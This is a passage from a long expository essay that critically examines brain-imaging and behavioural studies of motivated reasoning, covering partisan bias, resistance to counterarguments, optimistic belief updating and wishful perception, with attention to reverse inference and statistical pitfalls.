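P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

where P(X) is the probability that the process took place, judged before looking at the scan, and P(X | Z) is the probability after seeing that the region was active. P(Z | X) is how often the region is active when the process occurs, and P(Z | not X) is how often it is active when the process does not.

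Poldrack tested the idea on Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe famous for its role in language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. Of the 869 comparisons that involved language, 166 found activity there, or 19.1%. Of the 2,353 that did not involve language, 199 did, or 8.5%. If language and no language seem equally likely beforehand, then

P(language | active) = (0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

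Seeing activity in Broca's area therefore raises the probability that language is involved from 50% to 69%. This multiplies the odds by about 2.3, and Poldrack calls this multiplier, the Bayes factor, weak evidence by the usual convention. The factor was higher for smaller regions, at 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Poldrack cautions that the database sorts experiments into very coarse categories, so the figures are rough. Still, activity in Broca's area only modestly favours language, even though few regions have a better-known speciality.

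The anterior cingulate is probably a worse guide. Westen's team expected activity there because the region has been linked to detecting and resolving conflict, in this case between what a reasonable person could believe and what a partisan wanted to believe. But *Inferring mental states from imaging data*, a set of lecture slides by Poldrack, also links the region to errors, difficulty, pain and attention, among other things. Suppose it is active in 30% of experiments that involve conflict and 20% of those that don't (invented figures). The Bayes factor is then only 1.5, so activity there raises the probability of conflict from 50% to 60%.

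How believable the conclusion is also depends on how likely the process was before the scan. Suppose that activity in the insula and the striatum each multiplies the odds of its supposed process by 2.3, as activity in Broca's area does for language. A committed partisan who reads something damaging about his candidate weeks before an election is probably displeased, say with 80% probability. Insula activity would raise that to 90%, but most of that confidence comes from common sense rather than the scan. A rush of reward for reaching a biased conclusion is a more surprising idea, and the team did not predict it. If its probability starts at 20%, striatal activity raises it only to about 37%.

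The comparison with drug addiction adds little, even if the men did feel rewarded. As Mixing Memory notes, any rewarding experience activates the same system, including correctly classifying a chair.

Reverse inference was common well beyond this study. In a later dispute over political brain scans, critics attacked the conclusions of the neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni. Science's *Growing Pains for fMRI* (2008) reported that he had accused most of them of making similar inferences themselves. Poldrack agreed and called it a problem for the field. Del Pinal defends a more limited use of reverse inference, in which researchers choose between competing hypotheses about how the mind performs a task. This can work when the hypotheses predict activity in different parts of the brain.

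### Whether the partisans registered the contradiction

Popular accounts also made claims about where the bias arose. An article from the Association for Psychological Science first said that participants were "unable to see the contradiction", which sounds like a fault of encoding. A few sentences later, it said that they had detected their candidate's contradiction but had not let it affect their opinion, which would be a fault of readout. Westen writes that the brain registers the conflict between information and desire and then looks for a way to turn off the unpleasant feeling.

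The ratings show that partisans could recognize contradictions of this kind, since they readily did so when the opponent was responsible. But that doesn't establish that they noticed a particular contradiction by their own candidate. A Kerry supporter who presses 2 may have taken the second letter as support for the president's general approach and seen no contradiction, may have seen one and blamed it on Kerry's staff, or may be hiding what he thinks.

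The main contrast is poorly suited to telling these possibilities apart, because the neutral sets contained contradictions too. If partisans registered their own candidate's contradictions as well as Tom Hanks's, the brain activity involved would be equal in both conditions and would cancel out in the subtraction, as the activity in the reasoning areas did. The extra activity that remained would then have to reflect something else, such as the feelings that came with the contradiction.

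Those feelings are the best argument for the popular reading, since a supporter who is upset by a contradiction must have registered it in some form. The argument has some force, and distress is a reasonable guess even without a scan, given how people usually react to bad news about a favourite. But the second slide was damaging in other ways. In one Bush set, the president visits a veterans' hospital and says that those who risk their lives for the country deserve the best care. The next slide says that on the same day his administration announced it would cut off access to veterans' hospitals for about 164,000 former soldiers. A Bush supporter could dislike reading that, or resent it as an attack, without comparing it with the first slide.

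The scans also don't show whether the men were being honest. Westen and colleagues predicted that motivated reasoning would not involve regions linked to conscious control of emotion, and they took the lack of extra activity there as support for a process that is not deliberate. A man who knowingly conceals his opinion would probably need more control, so this is the kind of choice between hypotheses that Del Pinal has in mind. However, the evidence is thin. Farrow and colleagues told people to make a good impression and also found no activity above their threshold, so a small study can fail to detect deliberately flattering answers. Westen says that the team does not know whether the distress was conscious, though Carey's article describes the process as almost entirely unconscious.

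The experiment lacked a set of slides in which the candidate did not contradict himself. With consistent but equally unflattering pairs of statements about each man, the researchers could have measured the response to a contradiction separately for each target. Suppose that a contradiction by Tom Hanks raised some measure of activity by 4 units over a consistent pair. If the increase for the partisan's own candidate was also 4, that would suggest that the brain had recorded his contradiction normally, while an increase of 1 would suggest a weaker record. The researchers could then have checked whether the ratings followed that signal from one set to the next. If the signal was strong even for sets that a partisan rated 1 or 2, the problem would be in readout or in report. To tell which, the researchers would also have had to give him a reason to answer honestly, such as a bonus for matching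 the ratings of a neutral panel.

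## Arguments against firmly held beliefs, 2007 to 2021

In *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris (2016) used fMRI to scan 40 committed liberals as they read arguments against their firmly held beliefs. They measured the strength of each belief before and after. Half the beliefs were political, such as "Abortion should be legal". The others covered subjects such as health and history, for example that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb.

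Every participant had rated at least eight statements of each kind at 6 or 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In the scanner, each statement appeared for 10 seconds, followed by five challenges to it, each also shown for 10 seconds. The participant then saw the statement again and rated it again. To make the challenges compelling, the researchers often exaggerated or distorted the facts. For example, they challenged "The US should reduce its military budget" with the claim that Russia had nearly twice as many active nuclear weapons as the United States. Russia actually had about 1,740 active warheads and the United States about 2,150.

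| Average | Political | Non-political |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief after the challenges | 0.31 | 1.28 |
| Fall in belief about seven weeks later | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Time to read a challenge (seconds) | 4.98 | 4.74 |
| Time to give the new rating (seconds) | 4.14 | 5.01 |

Political beliefs weakened about a quarter as much as non-political ones. The difference seems to hold outside the United States too. In a preregistered repeat of the experiment, published in January 2026, 43 people with firm left-wing views were again more resistant to the political arguments than to the non-political ones. The partial recovery after seven weeks is harder to interpret, because Kaplan and colleagues had by then given participants a packet explaining how true each challenge was.

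The arguments may not have caused all of the immediate fall in ratings. The researchers chose statements that people had rated 6 or 7, and someone who picks 7 one day may pick 6 on another. A set of unchallenged statements would have shown how far ratings drift without any arguments. Opinions about abortion probably drift less than opinions about Edison, which would exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of belief.

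Participants pressed a button once they had read and understood each challenge, and they took slightly longer over the political ones, so they probably didn't protect their political beliefs by skimming. However, the button press doesn't show what they took in. After the scan, participants filled in a questionnaire about how credible and how challenging they had found the arguments, but it didn't test whether they remembered them.

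### What the scans showed

Challenges to political beliefs produced a higher blood signal than challenges to non-political beliefs in much of the default mode network, including the precuneus, posterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex. The signal in the dorsolateral prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex was higher during the non-political challenges. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that people defending a political belief disengage from the evidence in front of them, think about their own identity and search their memory for counterarguments. They link the orbitofrontal and dorsolateral regions to flexible thinking because both are active when people have to replace a learned rule with a new one.

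Somebody who disconnects from an argument may encode little of it, while somebody who searches for a reply and finds a good one must have encoded enough of the argument to answer it. The default mode network is active in both daydreaming and remembering, so the contrast cannot separate disconnecting from searching for a reply. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the longer reading times count somewhat against daydreaming. The blood signal is also an especially uncertain guide to oxygen use in this network.

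The researchers then averaged the brain activity for each statement across everyone who had read it, and compared these averages with how far belief in the statement fell. Statements that people defended more firmly produced a higher signal in the left dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, on the upper part of the frontal lobe's inner surface, and a lower signal in the left orbitofrontal cortex. But the firmly defended statements were mostly political, so these correlations may only reflect the difference between political and non-political statements. If the dorsomedial signal were about 5 for every political statement and 3 for every other statement, and belief fell by about 0.3 and 1.3 respectively, signal and resistance would correlate almost perfectly across the whole set, even if the signal couldn't predict which political beliefs were most resistant to change. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge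 this overlap. Testing the non-political statements separately would have helped, because belief in them changed enough for the analysis to have some variation to explain.

The last analysis compared participants' brain activity in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, and three parts of the insula. Kaplan and colleagues chose these regions because earlier studies had linked both structures to emotion. People with a higher signal in the amygdala and the dorsal anterior insula while they read the challenges changed their minds less (correlations of 0.36 and 0.35). The researchers suggest that these regions may signal a threat to deeply held beliefs, much as they would a physical threat.

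This is a reverse inference, and the design gives it little support. Political beliefs barely changed, so the researchers measured each person's resistance only on the non-political statements. The correlations therefore concern resistance to changing views on topics such as vitamins and light bulbs. Neither region was more active during political challenges than during non-political ones, although political challenges presumably pose a greater threat to identity. Kaplan and colleagues also propose that the amygdala signal may reflect distrust of the information, which would be reasonable because the challenges contained falsehoods.

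### Small samples and lenient thresholds

With 40 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be significant at the usual level of p < 0.05. The two reported correlations pass narrowly, with p-values of about 0.02 and 0.03. But the researchers tested four regions, and a simple correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. The two regions that missed significance had correlations of 0.29 and 0.26 in the same direction, so they differ little from the two that reached it. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.35 runs from about 0.04 to 0.60, or from almost no relationship to a strong one.

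Some earlier findings about politics and the brain have not replicated in larger samples. FORRT's *Neurocognitive correlates of liberalism and conservatism*, a record of replications, lists a 2007 study by David Amodio and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.59 between political orientation and the brain's response to errors. *Neural Correlates of Liberalism and Conservatism in a Post-communist Country* (Kremláček, Musil and colleagues, 2019) reports a nonsignificant correlation of −0.11 in 100 young Czechs. The original finding could still hold in the United States, since "liberal" and "conservative" may mean something different in Czech politics, but it does not generalize to every country.

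The whole-brain results raise a different statistical problem. In a map of 100,000 voxels with no real effect, about 1,000 would pass a threshold of Z = 2.3 by chance. Researchers therefore group neighbouring voxels above the threshold into clusters, and keep only clusters too large to be likely by chance. They usually aim for a 5% risk of finding even one false cluster anywhere in the brain. To calculate the minimum size, the software has to assume how quickly the similarity between voxels decreases with distance.

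Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested this procedure on scans of people at rest. They analysed the scans as though the people had been performing a task, so any "task activity" had to be false. With the threshold at Z = 2.3, some common analyses found at least one false cluster up to 60% of the time. In real scans, the similarity between voxels fell with distance more slowly than the software assumed, so chance produced larger clusters than expected. A threshold of Z = 3.1 produced far fewer false clusters.

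Kaplan and colleagues used Z = 2.3, but with the FLAME1 method, which often kept the error rate below 5% in these tests. This is only partly reassuring, because Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) explain in *Cluster failure revisited* that FLAME1 is expected to have such low error rates when people do not truly differ in their responses, as in a pretended task, and that the rates may rise in analyses more complicated than a simple group average. The default-mode contrast is a simple group average, but real participants surely differ in how they respond to an argument. The comparison across statements also involves belief change, so it has less protection against error.

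False clusters also appeared most often in the posterior cingulate. This is an awkward coincidence for the default-mode finding, but not a fatal one.

The default-mode difference covered several regions, and Kaplan had found a similar pattern in an earlier study of religious belief. Eklund and colleagues advise being very sceptical of clusters that barely reach significance, but think large clusters with very low p-values could survive a better analysis.

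Concern about fMRI in general also eased. The published version of the tests, *Cluster failure* (2016), seemed to cast doubt on most of the field. NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) narrowed the claim to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results. In 2018 Eklund and colleagues estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 published studies had used the most problematic setting. *Which Findings from the Functional Neuromaging Literature Can We Trust?* (2016) re-examined the real task studies from the original tests, using a standard that limits the proportion of false findings, and judged most of their significant clusters trustworthy.

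### Resistance without a motive

Even if every brain result is real, the liberals may have had good reasons to keep their political beliefs. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that participants probably knew more about the political topics, had heard similar challenges and had replies ready. Participants may also have spotted more of the distortions. Many of the political statements recommended a policy, while most of the non-political ones stated a fact, which evidence could more easily overturn. The non-political challenges may also have been better arguments.

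Kahan sets out what a truth-seeking person should do with new evidence, using Bayes' theorem in the form

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are how strongly the person believes something before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much better the evidence fits the belief than the alternative. Suppose someone is 95% sure that Edison invented the light bulb (odds of 19 to 1) and 99.9% sure of a political fact (999 to 1). They would rate both beliefs 7 on Kaplan's scale. They then read evidence against each, with a likelihood ratio of 1/10 in both cases. The odds on Edison fall to 1.9 to 1, or 66%, while the odds on the political fact fall to 99.9 to 1, or 99%. The first belief drops by 29 percentage points and the second by less than one, even though the person treated the evidence identically and had no motive to protect either belief.

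Familiar evidence should have even less effect. In one of Kahan's hypothetical examples, two Republicans have already read a climate study and adjusted their beliefs to it. When an experimenter shows them the study again, they rightly give it a likelihood ratio of 1 and do not change their beliefs. A liberal who has heard an argument about military spending many times may likewise have already taken it into account.

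Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, tried to separate the effects of party loyalty and prior belief. They asked Americans how far they agreed with arguments for and against human-caused warming, and what they already believed about it. Some participants had to answer within 28 seconds while memorizing a pattern of dots, which left them less capacity to reason. Participants with time to think judged the arguments more in line with their own prior beliefs. If people reason to defend their party, extra reasoning should also have increased the effect of party, but it did not once the researchers accounted for prior beliefs.

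The result removes one argument for motivated reasoning without showing that motives are absent. Bago and colleagues accept that party loyalty may have shaped the prior beliefs. They argue that a study has to rule out the effect of prior beliefs before resistance can count as evidence of a motive. Kaplan's experiment matched the beliefs only on a coarse seven-point scale, so it does not meet that standard.

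### Trust in the source

A strong prior belief can also give people a reason to doubt whoever contradicts it. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a source is always right and a 20% chance that its claims are no better than coin flips. The source then contradicts something the reader is 99% sure of. By Bayes' theorem, the reader should now think there is only a 7% chance that the source is reliable, and still be 92% sure of the belief. A reader who started out 60% sure should still think there is a 76% chance that the source is reliable, but be only 14% sure of the belief. This may partly explain why, in Kaplan's study, people who found the challenges less credible also changed their minds less.

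Moore, Hong and Cram (2021), in *Trust in information, political identity and the brain*, varied the source directly. They scanned 38 British people who opposed Brexit and analysed data from 35. Each person read short tweets about Brexit, presented as coming from the news sources they used most or least, and rated how true each tweet was and how it made them feel. The researchers treated the most-used sources as trusted and the least-used as distrusted, although people can trust a newspaper they never read.

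Participants believed tweets from trusted sources somewhat more (by 0.22 standard deviations). They believed good news about Brexit much less than bad news (by 0.79 standard deviations), even though the good news made them feel better (by 1.17 standard deviations). They therefore rejected information that contradicted their politics but was pleasant to read, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reject such information because it distresses them.

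As participants rated their belief, parts of the right cuneus and precuneus, at the back of the brain, were more active when a distrusted source reported good news or a trusted source reported bad news. Moore and colleagues suggest that participants were scrutinizing unwelcome claims from distrusted sources. But the activity also rose for bad news from trusted sources, which participants had little reason to dispute. Source and content affected the belief ratings separately, with no corresponding interaction. The researchers did not find the prefrontal activity they had expected.

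### The same videos, seen by liberals and conservatives

To isolate a motive, Kahan recommends keeping the evidence the same and changing only what is at stake for the person judging it. In one experiment he describes, everyone watched the same film of a protest. Some were told the protesters opposed abortion, and others that they were campaigning for gay rights. Viewers with opposing values disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked and screamed at passers-by, and the disagreement reversed when the stated cause changed. This result is much better evidence of a motive than resistance to an argument is, but it isn't conclusive, because a viewer who already thinks anti-abortion protesters are aggressive has some reason to interpret an ambiguous gesture that way.

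The film also raises the question of whether the viewers saw different things or described the same things differently. In *Conservative and liberal attitudes drive polarized neural responses to political content*, Leong, Chen and colleagues used fMRI to look for the point at which such differences arise. They showed 38 people 24 news clips, campaign advertisements and speeches about immigration, and divided them at the median into a more liberal and a more conservative group. They then measured how closely changes in each person's brain activity followed the average for each group. If a liberal's signal in some region correlates at 0.20 with the average of the other liberals and at 0.12 with the conservative average (invented figures), the two groups are responding differently there.

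This happened only in the left dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which other studies have linked to the interpretation of stories. The early visual and auditory cortex showed no significant difference. Leong and colleagues conclude that the groups took in the same sights and sounds but interpreted them differently. People whose dorsomedial activity was closer to one group's average, conservative or liberal, reported moving towards that group's position after a video.

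The finding makes it less likely that partisans simply look away from what they dislike. It leaves open how they encode an argument, because the early visual and auditory cortex do not represent the meaning of a speech. If a conservative hears a statistic about immigration and understands it as propaganda, that interpretation may be part of how the brain encodes the statistic or part of how it later uses it. The dorsomedial difference fits both possibilities, and it could also arise between two groups that have different knowledge and no motive.

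Leong and colleagues' result has some statistical advantages over Kaplan's, including a stricter threshold and a test that makes fewer assumptions about the scans. But when they tested whether pairs of people with closer views also had more similar brain activity, they found no significant relationship. Zebarjadi, Kluge and colleagues (2025), in *Polarized neural responses to political narratives are sensitive to small variations*, have since found diverging activity among 40 people in Finland whose views on immigration differed only slightly. This supports the general finding, though the sample was again small.

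Kaplan's results are harder to extend to conservatives because all the participants were liberals. Kaplan and colleagues mention earlier reports that conservatives have a larger right amygdala and avoid threats more. *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* (2024) confirmed a small link between conservatism and amygdala volume in 928 people. *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats* describes three failed attempts to replicate a 2008 finding that conservatives react more strongly to threatening images. These studies give little reason so far to expect a large difference between conservatives and liberals, but only scans of conservatives reading the same kind of challenges could settle the question.

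### Paying for correct answers

All these studies relied on what participants chose to say. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested how well such answers reflect what people believe. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under President Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under President Reagan. When the researchers offered participants small payments for correct answers and for admitting they didn't know, the gap between the parties' answers shrank sharply.

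One explanation is that people had recorded the unwelcome fact but withheld it, which would be a fault of report. Another is that they had no record of it and had been guessing in their party's favour. Suppose that 60 of 100 Republicans say the deficit rose under Clinton, and that payment reduces this to 30. If the 30 who changed their answer now say that it fell, they probably had some record of the fact. If they say "don't know", they had been guessing. Bullock and colleagues found that people often recognize their own ignorance, so guessing probably accounts for part of the change. Payment may also make people search their memory more carefully, in which case it corrects a fault of readout.

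*The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020) describes later research in which partisan disagreements about facts appeared to reflect real differences in belief. This is compatible with the earlier finding of insincere answers if some partisans give answers they don't believe and others are sincerely wrong.

Kaplan's participants had no such incentive and would be difficult to give one, because "Abortion should be legal" has no correct answer to reward. The researchers could instead have paid them to recall the challenges accurately. Good recall of arguments that had not changed a belief would show that participants had encoded them. If participants had poor recall of only the political challenges, that would suggest they had encoded those challenges poorly or forgotten them soon afterwards.

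## Studies in which a wish changed the neural signal, 2011 to 2022

In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) gave people good and bad news about their risk of misfortunes such as cancer and robbery. People remembered both kinds of news about equally well, but changed their estimates less after bad news. The researchers concluded from brain scans that optimistic people poorly register errors in their estimates when the news is bad. This study and later work on ambiguous pictures are the best-known evidence that a wish can distort how the brain records evidence, although other experiments have found that the brain encodes contrary evidence intact.

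### Estimating a risk twice

Nineteen people in an fMRI scanner read the names of 80 misfortunes, one at a time. They imagined each one happening to them, estimated how likely it was, and then saw its base rate, meaning how often it happens to people in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated every risk again.

The news was good if the base rate was lower than the person's first estimate, and bad if it was higher. The researchers calculated two quantities:

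estimation error = the gap between the first estimate and the base rate

update = how far the second estimate moved from the first

In their illustration, the base rate for cancer is 30%.

| | First estimate | Second estimate | Estimation error | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 40% | 31% | 10 | 9 |
| Bad news | 10% | 14% | 20 | 4 |

The person in this example corrects nine tenths of the error after good news but only a fifth after bad news. The difference measured in the study was smaller. In a regression that predicted each update from the estimation error, the average coefficient was 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad news, and all 19 people had a higher coefficient for good news. For half the misfortunes, people estimated the chance that the event would not happen, so the asymmetry cannot simply reflect a habit of treating high and low numbers differently.

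After the scan, people tried to recall the base rates, and their errors were about as large for good news as for bad, which suggests that they had encoded the unwelcome numbers. But by then they had seen each base rate a second time, after giving their second estimate, so the test may overstate how well they remembered the numbers when they revised their estimates.

### What the frontal cortex tracked

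Sharot, Korn and Dolan looked for regions where the blood signal at the moment the base rate appeared rose or fell with the size of the estimation error. After good news, the signal rose with the error in several regions, including the left inferior frontal gyrus, a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe. After bad news, the signal in the right inferior frontal gyrus fell as the error grew.

The researchers then used a questionnaire to divide people into a more optimistic group of 11 and a less optimistic group of eight. In the more optimistic group, the right frontal signal followed bad-news errors less closely. An error of 20 points might lower the signal by 2 units in a less optimistic person but by only 0.5 in a more optimistic one (invented figures). The groups did not differ detectably in how their brains tracked good news. People with more lopsided updates also tended to show weaker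 neural tracking of bad news (a correlation of 0.45).

The group difference was barely significant, and the researchers had compared the groups in four regions. The less optimistic people averaged about 12 on a scale from 0 to 24, so they were not pessimists.

In another result that is hard to reconcile with the rest, people who updated more after bad news showed a larger drop in right frontal activity when they saw the same news again. Activity in this region had fallen as errors grew, so a smaller error should have raised it. The researchers had predicted the drop because they expected activity to shrink with the error.

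Even if the main result is sound, it does not clearly show a fault of encoding. The evidence in this task is the base rate, which people could recall. The optimists' scans seemed to lack a strong signal of the gap between that number and their own estimate. Comparing the two is already a step in using the evidence, so the weak signal could equally reflect a fault of readout.

The signal could also be weak because people didn't change their minds. Right frontal activity predicted how far people would revise their estimates after bad news, so it may partly reflect the revision itself. An optimist who decides that the average doesn't apply to them ("nobody in my family has had cancer") would revise little and show less of this activity, even if their brain had recorded the number accurately.

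### Disrupting the left side

In *Selectively altering belief formation in the human brain* (2012), Sharot, Kanai and colleagues applied 40 seconds of rapid magnetic pulses to 30 people, who then did a shorter version of the risk task. Ten received the pulses over the left inferior frontal gyrus, ten over the right, and ten over a control site at the back of the head.

All ten people in the right-sided group updated more after good news than after bad, as did nine of the ten controls but only four of the ten people in the left-sided group. The left-sided group responded to good news about as much as the controls did, but more to bad news.

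The earlier scans would suggest a different result. If the right inferior frontal gyrus registers bad-news errors, disrupting it should make people neglect bad news even more. Disrupting the left, which tracked good-news errors, should weaken the response to good news. But the usual asymmetry between good and bad news remained after pulses to the right, and pulses to the left had no detectable effect on the response to good news. With only ten people per group, the study could have missed either effect.

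Sharot and colleagues suggest that the left inferior frontal gyrus normally stops unwelcome news from altering beliefs. If so, the brain records the news but this region blocks its use, which is a fault of readout. The memory results fit this account, since the three groups remembered the base rates about equally well. The researchers also speculate that disrupting the left side may release the right side from inhibition, which might improve its tracking of errors. They did not scan people during the task, so they could not tell whether this happened.

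### Whether the asymmetry is an artefact

These studies assume that people neglect bad news. Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that this apparent neglect is a statistical artefact. They compared people's updates with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner and found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments. They also warn that every available method of analysis has important weaknesses.

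An ideal reasoner does not simply adopt the base rate, because personal circumstances matter too. The comparison takes these into account with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = odds of one's own risk / odds of the average risk, as one first believed it to be

new odds of one's own risk = odds of the true base rate × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman reasonably believes her odds of getting some illness are half the average because she has healthy habits, so her likelihood ratio is 0.5. She then learns that the base rate is 30%. The table shows how she should respond, depending on what she had thought the average was. A positive update moves her estimate in the direction the label implies, which is down for good news and up for bad.

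| Average she expected | First estimate for herself | Second estimate for herself | Label in the experiment | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 17.6% | Good news | 15.7 |
| 40% | 25.0% | 17.6% | Bad news | −7.4 |
| 20% | 11.1% | 17.6% | Bad news | 6.5 |

She reasons perfectly in every case, yet her average update is 15.7 points for good news and slightly below zero for bad news. Most of this gap comes from the middle row. There she learns that the illness is rarer than she thought, which is good news, but the experiment classifies it as bad because 30% is higher than her estimate of her own risk.

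Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, reply that this problem is real but small. Participants in two earlier studies had also estimated the average risk, and the asymmetry remained when researchers labeled news as good or bad by comparing the base rate with that estimate. One of these studies, *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014), found that people also revised their estimates of the average risk asymmetrically. Their prior beliefs could explain that asymmetry, but the asymmetry in how they revised estimates of their own risk held up under different definitions of good news.

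Part of the problem remains even with correct labels. In the table, expecting 40% and expecting 20% are equally large mistakes about the average, but the ideal updates are 7.4 and 6.5 points. They differ because the woman thinks she is safer than average. If she thought her odds were twice the average, the ideal update would instead be larger after bad news (12.8 points against 11.0).

The two sides disagree about what likelihood ratios people have. Garrett and Sharot object that Shah and colleagues gave nearly all their simulated reasoners a ratio below 1, with an average of 0.70. The average was 1.12 in Garrett and Sharot's own data, and another research group found 1.55. But the average could be above 1 even if most ratios were below 1. If three quarters of the ratios were 0.7 and the rest were 2.4, the average would be about 1.12 even though people thought they were safer than average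 for most misfortunes.

Garrett and Sharot compared each update with the ideal one, which avoids relying on the average ratio. In data from 32 people, updates fell further from the ideal after bad news than after good. This is better evidence of a real asymmetry than the raw updates are, although the sample was small.

### Events nobody cares about

The choice of misfortunes can also create an asymmetry. Suppose the base rate is 30% and people's first estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Those who guess too high will be wrong by 35 points on average, and those who guess too low by 15. If everyone then moves halfway to the base rate, the average updates are 17.5 and 7.5 points. The larger update follows the news that the event is less likely than people thought, so it looks like optimism if the event is a misfortune and would look like pessimism if the event were pleasant.

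Shah and colleagues found seemingly pessimistic updating about pleasant events. Garrett and Sharot attribute this to the study's list of mostly rare events, and they confirmed with simulations that such a list produces this pattern even when the simulated people have no wishes. The original experiments on optimistic updating used base rates between 10% and 70% and allowed estimates between 3% and 77%, which left equal room for error at both ends of the scale. When Garrett and Sharot ran a new experiment with a balanced list of everyday events, they found optimistic updating for both pleasant and unpleasant ones.

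A direct way to test for a motive is to use events that people do not care about. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) did this in *Optimism where there is none*, in three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total. They found seemingly biased updating even though nobody had a reason to prefer one answer. The results also varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways they could not interpret.

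Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, dispute this too. They point out that Burton and colleagues used mostly rare events on a scale from 0 to 100%, which would produce the asymmetry by itself. The main analysis also assumed that everyone had the same bias, which makes false positives more likely. Burton and colleagues also left a fourth experiment, with 200 people, out of the combined results. With it included, three of four supplementary analyses were no longer significant, but their p-values of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07 are hardly evidence that there was no bias.

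Garrett and Sharot then ran their own experiment with 100 people and a balanced set of events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. Two standard analyses found no asymmetry. But of the three other methods Burton and colleagues had used, one found a significant bias in the same direction as theirs, and two found a significant bias in the opposite direction. A sound method should find no bias when people have no preference. The experiment therefore supports the standard analyses, but also Burton and colleagues' complaint that the result depends on the method. FORRT's record for Burton and colleagues lists this as the only replication so far, so it includes none by an independent team.

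Some optimistic updating about one's own risks may well be real, but its size is uncertain. The dispute also affects the brain scans, because the researchers in 2011 did not ask people to estimate the average risk. An optimist might correctly believe that the average is 30% and put her own risk at 18%. The base rate doesn't surprise her, yet the experiment records an error of 12 points. If optimists are more likely than other people to think they are safer than average, the calculated errors measure their surprise less accurately. Their brain activity could then follow those errors less closely even if it registered every real surprise accurately.

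### Faces, scenes and a bet

Pictures make it easier to specify what an accurate record would contain. Psychologists have long reported that people see what they want to see. In one classic study, Dartmouth and Princeton students watched the same football game, and each group reported more fouls by the other team. But *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* explains that such findings could reflect a bias in what people report seeing rather than in what they see.

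In 2019, a team based mainly at Stanford University tried to separate the two. They scanned 30 people who judged whether the face or the scene was stronger in blended images, earning 10 cents for each correct answer. Before each image appeared, a supposed teammate or opponent bet 40 cents on whether it would be mostly face or mostly scene. If a teammate bet on a face, participants won 40 cents when the image was mostly face and lost 40 cents when it was mostly scene, whatever they answered.

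| Teammate bets on "face" | Person answers "face" | Person answers "scene" |
|---|---|---|
| Image is mostly face | +50 cents | +40 cents |
| Image is mostly scene | −40 cents | −30 cents |

The bet gives the person a reason to hope for a face but no reason to claim to have seen one, because the correct answer pays 10 cents more in both rows. The bet also isn't evidence of what the image shows, because people knew that the teammate had not seen it, and bets were right exactly half the time.

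Even so, people chose the category they hoped for more often. When an opponent bet on a face, people had reason to hope for a scene, and they leaned towards "scene". This makes it unlikely that the word "face" in the bet had just brought faces to mind. The most biased people earned the least money. The team found the same behaviour in another 28 people who did the task outside the scanner.

The payments matter because earlier experiments had paid people more for correctly reporting one category than the other. If a correct "face" pays more than a correct "scene", a person who is unsure should say "face". Those experiments found a bias in people's answers but not in their perception, as one would expect if they were trying to earn as much as possible.

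### Two ways to bias a judgment

The Stanford team analysed the answers with a drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person collects noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two thresholds, one for each answer. The starting point is the total before any evidence arrives. The drift rate is the average speed at which the evidence moves the total towards a threshold.

Suppose that the threshold for "face" is at 0 and the threshold for "scene" is at 2. An evenly balanced image has a drift rate of zero, so a person who starts at 1 will answer "scene" half the time. A wish for a scene could change this in two ways:

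- It could move the starting point to 1.1. The total now has less far to go to reach "scene". With no drift, the chance of reaching that threshold is 1.1/2, or 55%.
- It could raise the drift rate to 0.1, so that the same image supplies slightly more evidence for a scene. If the person starts midway, the chance of answering "scene" is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−av)

where a is the distance between the thresholds, v is the drift rate, and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time. With a = 2 and v = 0.1, P is again 55%.

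The team treated a shifted starting point as a response bias, because it favours an answer before the person has seen anything. They treated a changed drift rate as a perceptual bias, because it affects how evidence builds up from the image. In this example, both bias the answers equally, but with the shifted starting point people reach "scene" sooner on average than "face", while with the changed drift rate they take equally long to reach either answer.

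The researchers fitted four versions of the model to people's answers and response times. They compared the versions using a score that penalizes complexity, where a lower score is better.

| What the wish could change | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,735 |
| Starting point only | 12,619 |
| Drift rate only | 12,546 |
| Both | 12,535 |

The version with both biases did best, but the version with only a change in drift rate came close. The estimated starting point shifted only from the midpoint to about 51% of the way towards the desired answer. The 95% interval for this shift just included zero, while the interval for the change in drift rate did not. The evidence is therefore somewhat stronger for a perceptual bias than for a response bias, provided that the drift rate measures perception. The researchers acknowledge that it might not. A preference for one answer that grows while a person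 looks at the image would also change the drift rate.

### The brain signals that went with each bias

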